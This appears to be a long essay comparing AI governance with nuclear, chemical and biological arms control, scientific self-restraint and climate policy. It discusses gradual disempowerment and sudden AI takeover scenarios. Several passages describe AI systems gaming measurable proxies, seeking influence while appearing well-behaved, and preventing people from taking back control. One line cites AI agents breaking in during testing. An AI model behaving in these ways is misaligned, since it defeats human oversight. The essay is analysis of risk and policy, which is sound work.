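India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Any member may leave with three months' notice, so the treaty binds only countries that choose to stay in, a weakness Barrett also found in environmental agreements. The five recognised nuclear powers haven't disarmed, although the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

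Keeping the number of nuclear states low also doesn't prevent accidents in those states. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine being harassed by American ships reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Historians dispute how close either incident came to war. Still, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is partly luck, so not all of it is evidence of good control.

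### The end of New START

Treaties limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for more than half a century. The last one, New START, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026.

Verification had broken down first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to keep to the limits. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that governments had already abandoned three other treaties that made military competition in Europe more predictable. Those treaties covered intermediate-range missiles, surveillance flights and conventional forces.

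President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump didn't take up the offer. Trump wants a treaty that includes China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. China refuses, and Russia says that Britain and France should then be included too. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) quotes an analyst who says China avoided committing itself to three-way negotiations.

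Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, with about 1,700 of them deployed. The deployed figure is above New START's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The immediate concern is that each country could load some of its other 2,300 or so warheads onto missiles it already has. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show how many warheads are inside a missile, which New START's inspectors used to check.

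### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that fear of cheating can't be the only reason states don't limit their weapons, since a state could remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections. But inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where the guards stand and how thick the doors are. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side attack.

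A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these needs can conflict. Suppose a state can try to arm in secret at a cost of 1, with a 10 per cent chance of getting a weapon worth 40. An attempt is then worth 3 on average (0.1 × 40 − 1). A rival offers the state concessions worth 10 and withdraws them if the weapon appears or if the rival detects a failed attempt.

- With only spies and satellites, the rival detects one failed attempt in ten. The cheat loses the concessions 19 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), an average loss of 1.9. It gains 3, so it cheats.
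- With inspectors who detect every attempt, it is certain to lose all 10, so it complies.
- Now suppose that what the inspectors learn would make an attack worth 8 more to the rival. The rival will stay peaceful only if it keeps 8 of the 10 for itself. That leaves 2 as a reward for compliance, and even certain detection can't deter an attempt worth 3.

In the last case no agreement works, although both sides would be better off with one.

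Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered battleships and other large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even where it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. An article in War on the Rocks applies the same trade-off to proposals for checking who is training powerful AI.

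### One treaty without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western intelligence services were suspicious but couldn't investigate on site, and the full size of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

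Members then spent years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss most cheats while exposing American biodefence work and company secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory would lead us to expect this objection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. It requires members to destroy their stockpiles and factories and, as Law Street Media describes, to accept snap inspections at the request of other members. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them while international inspectors watched. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

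Inspectors could only supervise the destruction of what governments declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and used sarin again in 2017. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire stockpile. The following March, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Governments could have requested a snap inspection in such cases, but none requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

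Inspectors probably account for some of the difference between the two treaties, since they let governments confirm that others were destroying their stockpiles. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also came after the Cold War, when Russia and the United States wanted to get rid of old, leaking munitions anyway. The same inspectors would also have found violations of the Biological Weapons Convention harder to detect. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, but it can grow a large batch of bacteria from a few vials, using equipment that also makes vaccines.

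### Scientists who stopped their own work

Scientists have sometimes agreed to limits before any government required them. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

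The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the research. They matched precautions to the estimated risk. Safer experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and the most dangerous were postponed. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into binding conditions for its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as experience suggested most of the work was safe.

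The pause delayed some scientists by months and others by several years. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because American rules required maximum containment for cloning the human insulin gene. Researchers working with the company Genentech made insulin first, using synthetic DNA that the rules didn't cover. Patients lost little, since insulin made by bacteria was on sale by 1982. But the organisers at Asilomar had left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet weapons scientists were adopting the same techniques.

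Agreement among scientists was less effective with human embryos. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until scientists had resolved questions of safety and society broadly agreed. Children can pass such edits, called *germline* changes, on to their own children. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits didn't reproduce the natural mutation he had meant to copy, and the girls didn't need them, because doctors already had simpler ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

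Several foreign scientists had known of He's plans, and some had advised against them, but none warned the public. After the birth, almost every scientist who commented condemned him, and nobody outside his group is known to have repeated the experiment. Most families have lost little from this restraint, since a couple who carry a disease gene can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The restraint may weaken as editing improves. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

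The call not to create mirror life came earlier in a technology's development. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of these molecules. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might then infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought making one would take at least another decade and recommended that nobody try.

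Some members of the group had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. They gave up an interesting project, but mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly, don't require a living mirror cell. Researchers still disagree about where the limit should be. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would help make such drugs but would also bring researchers closer to making mirror bacteria.

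### Why small groups could pause

Olson made an exception for small groups, and these cases fit it fairly well. In 1974 few laboratories could do the riskiest experiments. Their heads knew one another, reviewed one another's papers and mostly relied on the same few funders. A pause that everyone joined also put no laboratory at a disadvantage, because each could resume where it had stopped.

One member can still break such an agreement. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions, for fear of helping Germany. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and others followed. A scheme for withholding papers succeeded only in 1940. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes how journals in such a scheme could record who had made a discovery and release the details later, so scientists didn't have to give up the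 credit.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* finds the same dependence on a few people in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. For decades most climate scientists avoided the subject, partly because they feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 2006 a leading climate journal published an essay by the ozone chemist Paul Crutzen arguing for research. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

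*AI Impacts' Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. The mirror-life scientists acted before anyone could make a mirror bacterium. He Jiankui, by contrast, needed only a widely available editing method, a fertility clinic and willing parents.

### Is restraint rarer than people suppose?

Grace lists seemingly valuable technologies that people held back out of concern for safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, recreational drugs and much medical research. She uses it to dispute the common view that humanity will develop technology as far as it can because somebody will always profit from the next step. She also thinks the pressure to use a valuable discovery is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a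 mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has studied three cases in detail. It looks for "resisted technological temptations", in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms to others or ethical concerns. Its collection, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives these rough estimates of what people gave up:

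| Technology | Money | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | – |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion a year | 1,000–10,000 a year |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion | 100,000–1 million |

AI Impacts sees a serious problem with these large figures because nobody could have collected most of the money. Earlier vaccines would have benefited the whole world, but Pfizer could sell only as many doses as it could make. The temptation for the people making the decision might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. In this reverse of the pollution problem, a company or government passes up a useful technology because others would get most of the benefit.

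Geoengineering is the best candidate for a technology that countries have held back from using despite a real incentive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that cooling the planet with reflective particles would cost $1–10 billion a year and be worth at least tens of billions a year to a large country. By these estimates, one country could profit by acting alone, but none has. Opposition from scientists and campaigners explains much of the lack of research, but governments also have a selfish reason to wait, because nobody knows how safe geoengineering would be.

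To measure how common restraint is, someone would have to start with technologies that looked profitable and count how many of them people held back from pursuing. The AI governance researcher Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need investigation. A longer list would make it harder to call restraint unheard-of, but it wouldn't show how many technologies looked profitable in total.

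Grace's examples also include restraint that was probably a mistake. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If a vaccine would have prevented a tenth of those deaths and the ban delayed it by ten years, the ban led to half a million deaths. Her examples are fairly strong evidence that institutions can slow a useful technology, but much weaker evidence that they choose the right technologies to slow.

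### Do states give up only what they don't need?

Grace herself suggests that some banned weapons may just not be useful. The military history blog ACOUP argues in *Collections* (2020) that the strongest modern armies gave up poison gas because it works badly for them. A mask and suit that protect a soldier from gas cost about $500, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Gas also lingers on ground that a fast-moving army wants to cross. Since the First World War, its main users have been weaker armies, above all Iraq's in the 1980s and Syria's during its civil war.

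In 1899 governments promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. According to The New York Review of Books, every major belligerent of the First World War except the United States had made that promise, but they used gas anyway once they thought it might break the stalemate in the trenches. In an early version of the Collingridge dilemma, the American delegate in 1899, Alfred Mahan, had refused because nobody had yet built such shells, so nobody could know whether they were crueller than ordinary ones.

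But strong armies sometimes saw a use for gas. The Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* notes that Soviet plans in the 1960s for invading Europe called for extensive use of nerve gas, which would kill people but leave factories and bridges standing. *Long Ignored* (Cross, 2017) disputes the view that chemical and biological weapons have no place in modern conflict, citing their use against insurgents, who rarely have masks. Fear of retaliation also discouraged the use of gas in the Second World War. The general who commanded Germany's chemical troops later said that using gas against the Normandy landings could have had incalculable consequences for Germany, because the Allies controlled the air.

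Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the claim that states give up only weapons they have little use for. South Korea faced a hostile neighbour and would have found a bomb very useful, but American pressure made building one less attractive and American protection made it less necessary. Replying that South Korea therefore had little use for a bomb makes the claim circular, because any weapon a state gives up then counts as one it didn't need. Treaties and alliances can change how useful a weapon is. So can a ban on development, since engineers don't improve a weapon they aren't allowed to work on.

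It is more convincing to claim only that restraint lasts longest when the restrained party gives up little. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Its example is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against ballistic missiles. Neither country could build an effective defence at the time. The United States left in 2002, when its government wanted to build the defences that the treaty prohibited.

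## Slow and sudden ways of losing control over AI

AI could cause harm through one actor's decision, as when a government uses nuclear weapons, or without anyone wanting the harm, as when carbon dioxide warms the planet. The comparison with climate change fits only the second case. Writers on AI often discuss both as *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, or the institutions that depend on them.

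### Bostrom's four kinds of vulnerability

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back once we have drawn it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

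His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop small groups before they act, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Most care about money, status and comfort, but a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. By devastation he means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade.

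Bostrom describes four ways this could happen, each with an imaginary example:

- *Easy nukes.* Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would contain about 8,000 such people.
- *Safe first strike.* Whichever superpower attacks first survives almost unharmed, so fear alone could push both into war.
- *Worse global warming.* A great many actors each have a reason to do slight damage, and the sum devastates civilisation.
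- *Surprising strangelets.* A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet. Better coordination wouldn't have helped, because everyone would have agreed to go ahead.

Only the "worse global warming" scenario is a problem of scale. Bostrom constructs it by changing some facts about the real world. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, we might face warming of 15°C or 20°C instead of 3°C. Fossil fuels could also have been cheaper and clean energy harder to develop. Carbon dioxide might have built up with little visible effect before temperatures shot up, and artificial cooling might have been impossible.

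Global warming depends on many ordinary people taking part. If only one person in a million drove a car, nobody would worry about exhaust. A policy that stops half of all driving prevents about half of the harm. With easy nukes, stopping 99 per cent of the 8,000 would-be bombers still leaves 80. This is why Bostrom thinks protection against such a technology would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

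Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes a map of possible technologies that would show where the dangerous ones are. Such a map would probably help least in the "worse global warming" scenario, where each use of the technology looks harmless.

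AI risks fall into several of these classes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides them into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Someone who misuses a model to design a deadly germ is like the bomber with the battery. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. It resembles the physics experiment if nobody saw the danger, or the first strike if the makers saw it but went ahead for fear of a rival. Systemic risks, in which no single actor intends the harm and many share responsibility, resemble global warming.

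### How institutions could come to need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a systemic risk of this kind in detail. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but mainly because these institutions can't run without people. AI could end that dependence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

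Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms need workers, who spend their pay on things they want, so firms make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from two economists, wages rise at first, while people still do the tasks that machines can't, and then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages in the early years would therefore be poor evidence that all is well. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, so employers would need AI sooner.

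Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and converse, so a harmful belief might one day keep spreading even after it ruins the communities that hold it. People who avoid AI may also find it harder to take part in cultural life, much as a student who leaves TikTok misses what her friends are talking about.

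Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so rulers have to be careful. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments depend less on taxing their citizens, they can often ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens even less.

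Norway complicates this argument because it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people at all.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to restrain another moves the problem instead of solving it. If AI takes people's jobs, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. A government that protected citizens from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they read and hear. Companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising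 against any limits, as tobacco companies did for decades.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the severe outcome, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come afterwards, by making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this kind of remedy would leave people dependent on the state.

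The step from relative to absolute disempowerment seems the weakest part of the argument. A very rich society could feed and house everyone for a small fraction of its output. People would starve only if nobody who still had power was willing to spend that fraction on them.

### Twenty supermarket chains

Firms might hand decisions over to AI even if they would rather keep them. Suppose twenty supermarket chains each make a profit of 10 a year, and human managers decide what to stock, what to charge and whom to hire. A chain that gives these decisions to AI saves 2 a year. It also makes price competition fiercer, which costs each of the other chains 0.1 and benefits shoppers by the same amount.

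| Chains that have switched to AI | Profit of a chain that has switched | Profit of a chain with human managers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 9 |
| 19 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 10.1 | – |

A chain earns 2 more by switching, whatever its rivals do. So all twenty switch, and each ends up with 10.1, about what it had before. Shoppers receive 38 of the 40 that the chains save.

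Up to this point, the switch has done more good than harm, but it does harm elsewhere by reducing people's influence. If each of the 20 chains employed 1,000 managers, 20,000 people have lost their jobs. They used to pay income tax, they could refuse an order to cheat suppliers, and they could go on strike. Each chain removed only a twentieth of that influence, and supermarkets are a small part of the economy, but banks, newspapers and ministries may be making the same choice for the same reason.

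If one chain regretted the change ten years later, bringing back human managers would cost it 2 a year. It would also struggle to find any, because young people would have stopped training for the job. If a law made all twenty chains bring managers back, each would lose only 0.1 a year, plus the cost of retraining. As with CFCs, a rule that binds every competitor is much easier for each of them to accept. However, shoppers would lose the 38 they had gained and could vote against politicians who supported the law. Foreign chains that still used AI could also undercut the domestic ones.

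The example assumes that AI makes these decisions well enough to save money. No chain would switch if the AI's mistakes cost more than the AI saved.

### Why there may be no moment of failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) why people might fail to stop such a decline. Trial and error, he notes, works best for goals we can measure quickly. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. An AI system that tries a huge number of strategies will find many more ways to discourage reports. If officials then measure how safe people feel, the system will learn to make people feel safe even when they aren't.

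People can improve the measures for a while. Eventually, Christiano argues, the systems become too complicated for people to check, and AI systems that pursue simple measures of their own take over the checking. Many people would sense that something had gone wrong, but incomes would still be rising, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether things were getting worse. A state that slowed down would fall behind others economically and militarily.

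On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AI systems in such a world to 100 billion employees. By the time people wanted to take the work back, they would have no other way of getting it done, and the employees could stop them from trying.

Climate scientists can measure warming with thermometers, but no equivalent exists for human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the share of popular content that people still create. These would be rough indicators, but a steep fall in labour's 60 per cent share of the American economy would be hard to dismiss, because that share has long been stable.

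### Slow damage with a sudden end

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks from *accumulative* ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out or permanently cripples humanity. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risks to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

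In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos are so common that people can't hold a rational public debate, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch almost everyone. A society in this state could collapse after a shock that a healthier one would survive.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, losing control doesn't require such a shock, because institutions may keep working smoothly, but for somebody else. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes deliberate harm, with private laboratories using AI to make deadlier pathogens, so measures against problems of scale would remove only some of the dangers she describes. The scenario is a thought experiment, and she gives no probability for it. But if she is right, work on familiar problems such as deepfakes and surveillance also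 reduces the risk of catastrophe.

### Why the sudden route is different

In the usual version of a decisive risk, a company builds an AI system that is far more capable than people and whose goal differs slightly from the one the company intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off and it controls more resources. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a system told to prove a mathematical theorem takes over the Earth's resources to build computers, and it need not hate people to do so.

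Christiano's essay adds a scenario involving many AI systems. Training rewards good behaviour, but a system seeking influence would also behave well, because that is how it would gain more. Such systems might stay useful until there were so many of them that people couldn't recover if they all failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, so a slow loss of control can lead to a sudden one.

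Lessons from harms that accumulate gradually mostly don't apply to a sudden AI takeover. If nineteen of the twenty supermarket chains had kept their human managers, people would have kept most of their influence over supermarkets. But safety from a takeover is a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends on the least careful AI developer, so nineteen careful developers can't make up for one careless one.

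Governments also can't count on tightening weak limits as measurements come in, the way they did with CFCs, because a sudden takeover might leave nothing to measure until it was too late. Christiano worries that people might fix small failures so well that they never see the medium-sized failure that could persuade governments to act. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test were clear warnings, but nobody can be sure that a warning would come before a larger failure.

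The pressure to take risks does apply to AI. Bostrom imagines that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had estimated a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be certain whether it would. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. An AI developer who fears a careless rival has a similar reason to hurry.

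### Whether slow adoption gives people time

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread the way electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between the invention of a method, its development into products and the spread of those products through society. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and AI code editors as one of a product. Moving from one stage to the next takes time, and they argue that adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

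The history of electricity in factories supports this view. Around 1900, many factories replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was. The big productivity gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around a small motor for each machine. A hospital that wanted AI to make its decisions would similarly have to change its records, training, insurance and legal responsibilities. Each change would give someone a chance to notice problems and object.

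Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also challenges the sudden route. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the usual conception of "superintelligent" AI incoherent. In a follow-up, they argue that there is no level of capability at which AI will suddenly transform society. They recommend policies that make society resilient and reduce uncertainty. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

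The objection works better against Kasirzadeh's scenario, where so many jobs disappear by 2040, than against gradual disempowerment. If the twenty supermarket chains switched one at a time, two years apart, the change would take forty years and have the same result. Forty years would let most managers retire in their old jobs and give parliament many chances to act, though it might not use them. Governments cleaned up car exhaust in about that time, but greenhouse gas emissions still haven't begun a lasting decline after more than thirty years of climate talks.

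The two sides also disagree about how much AI will be able to do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* finds the same split in economic forecasts. Those that predict explosive growth assume AI will be able to do almost any intellectual work, while those that predict growth of a few per cent over a decade consider only what recent models can do. The history of electricity can't tell us how quickly firms would adopt AI that could do a manager's thinking, because electricity could not do that work.

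*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it isn't evidence against the essay. Anthropic's growing reliance on AI systems to develop AI is better evidence against it, because it shows that a firm can hand over skilled work quickly when its rivals are racing. But software companies face few safety rules and understand the tools unusually well, so hospitals and courts could still take decades to do the same.

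### Whether people would notice and fight back

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe people as onlookers. He argues that both accounts contain only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real societies also resist changes that hurt them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against advanced AI and tried to sabotage it by corrupting training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than weavers did.

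He also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its economy. If people in one country were losing influence, other countries could see it and choose differently. This is a strong argument against any forecast of a steady, worldwide decline.

Jedlička is less fair when he implies that Kulveit and colleagues ignore the ways society could slow AI down. They discuss several and argue that these could fail or shift the problem elsewhere. He also doesn't claim that resistance would end well. He expects that workers and companies that depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it, and that their conflict with its opponents could be severe. By his own account, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and today's protests are too small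 to stop the spread of AI.

The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike was more successful, winning limits on how studios could use AI. The writers won partly because the studios couldn't make new shows without them. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios far less. People would therefore have the most power to resist while employers and governments still needed them, but that is also when the losses would be smallest and easiest to dismiss.

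## Whether AI is harder to govern than climate change

Many writers look to climate policy for lessons about AI, as Wiener and Rowell (2025) do in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*. In *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems*, Ojanen (2025) instead examines how the two problems differ, using eight attributes that affect how well governments can deal with them. He concludes that climate change might be the harder long-term problem.

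### Eight attributes

Anyone can apply Ojanen's list to the evidence. It comes out roughly like this:

- *Scientific certainty.* AI is harder. The UN's climate panel can estimate how much warming another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody can give a comparable figure for the danger from a more capable model. The UN's scientific panel on AI produced its first report only in 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) mentions.
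- *Spread in space.* Climate change is harder, because every country contributes to it and those that suffer most have often emitted least. AI could also do harm anywhere, but a few countries host nearly all frontier development.
- *Spread in time.* Climate change is probably harder, because many of the people who pay to cut emissions won't live to see most of the benefit.
- *Linearity*, meaning whether effects grow in proportion to their causes. AI is harder. Warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, at least until a tipping point. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns of hard-to-predict changes and cascading failures in AI, and recommends adaptive methods from environmental policy.
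- *Path dependence.* Climate change is harder for now. Power stations, roads and suburbs commit people to decades of emissions, while most hospitals could still switch off their AI tools tomorrow.
- *Accountability.* The two are about even. Statisticians can calculate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but nobody can trace a flood to one country's exhaust. An AI company can often check its logs to see what its model did, but not once other people have downloaded the model.
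- *Capacity to act.* AI is harder. Engineers know how to replace most fossil fuels, but nobody knows how to reliably control a system more capable than people. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on limiting climate change with the handful of underfunded institutes that work on AI safety.
- *Cost.* This depends on the policy. Testing models and inspecting data centres would cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system. A long halt to AI development could cost more, if it delayed large medical and economic gains.

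We can't settle the question by counting verdicts, since one attribute may matter more than the other seven.

### Why climate change divides generations

Ojanen bases his conclusion on timing, arguing that climate change involves a more evident conflict between generations than AI does. A carbon tax costs today's voters money, and people born in 2080 can't vote for it. Governments also discount future damage. At 3 per cent a year, $1,000 of damage counts as $52 today if it is a century away and $744 if it is ten years away. The Resources essay puts the greatest climate risks decades or centuries away, but notes that some AI experts fear a catastrophe within several years.

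If those experts are right, even selfish voters have a reason to want protection from AI. The economist Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or $5,000 a year spread over twenty years. Shulman and Thornley also argue, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, that the case for preventing AI disasters doesn't depend on concern for distant generations. But such calculations need an estimate of the risk, which people disagree about, and the money is well spent only if it reduces that risk.

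A danger to people alive today doesn't end free-riding. The twenty countries in Barrett's model all suffered from the pollution themselves, and they still wouldn't reduce it. An early catastrophe would also leave less time to build institutions. Even the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. If people lose influence to AI gradually, the conflict between generations returns, because today's firms and shoppers get the savings while their grandchildren lose control.

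Ojanen is probably right that people have more selfish reasons to act on AI than on climate change, but that alone doesn't make AI easier to govern. He also warns that both problems could cause irreversible lock-in and recommends precaution for both.

### An index that ranks AI as harder

Dasdan (2025) concludes the opposite in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper. He claims that transformative AI (human-level systems or better) is orders of magnitude harder to govern than climate change. He lists five conditions that together trap people in a bad outcome, and grades each as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000).

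| Condition | Climate change | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors decide independently | 1,000 | 1,000 |
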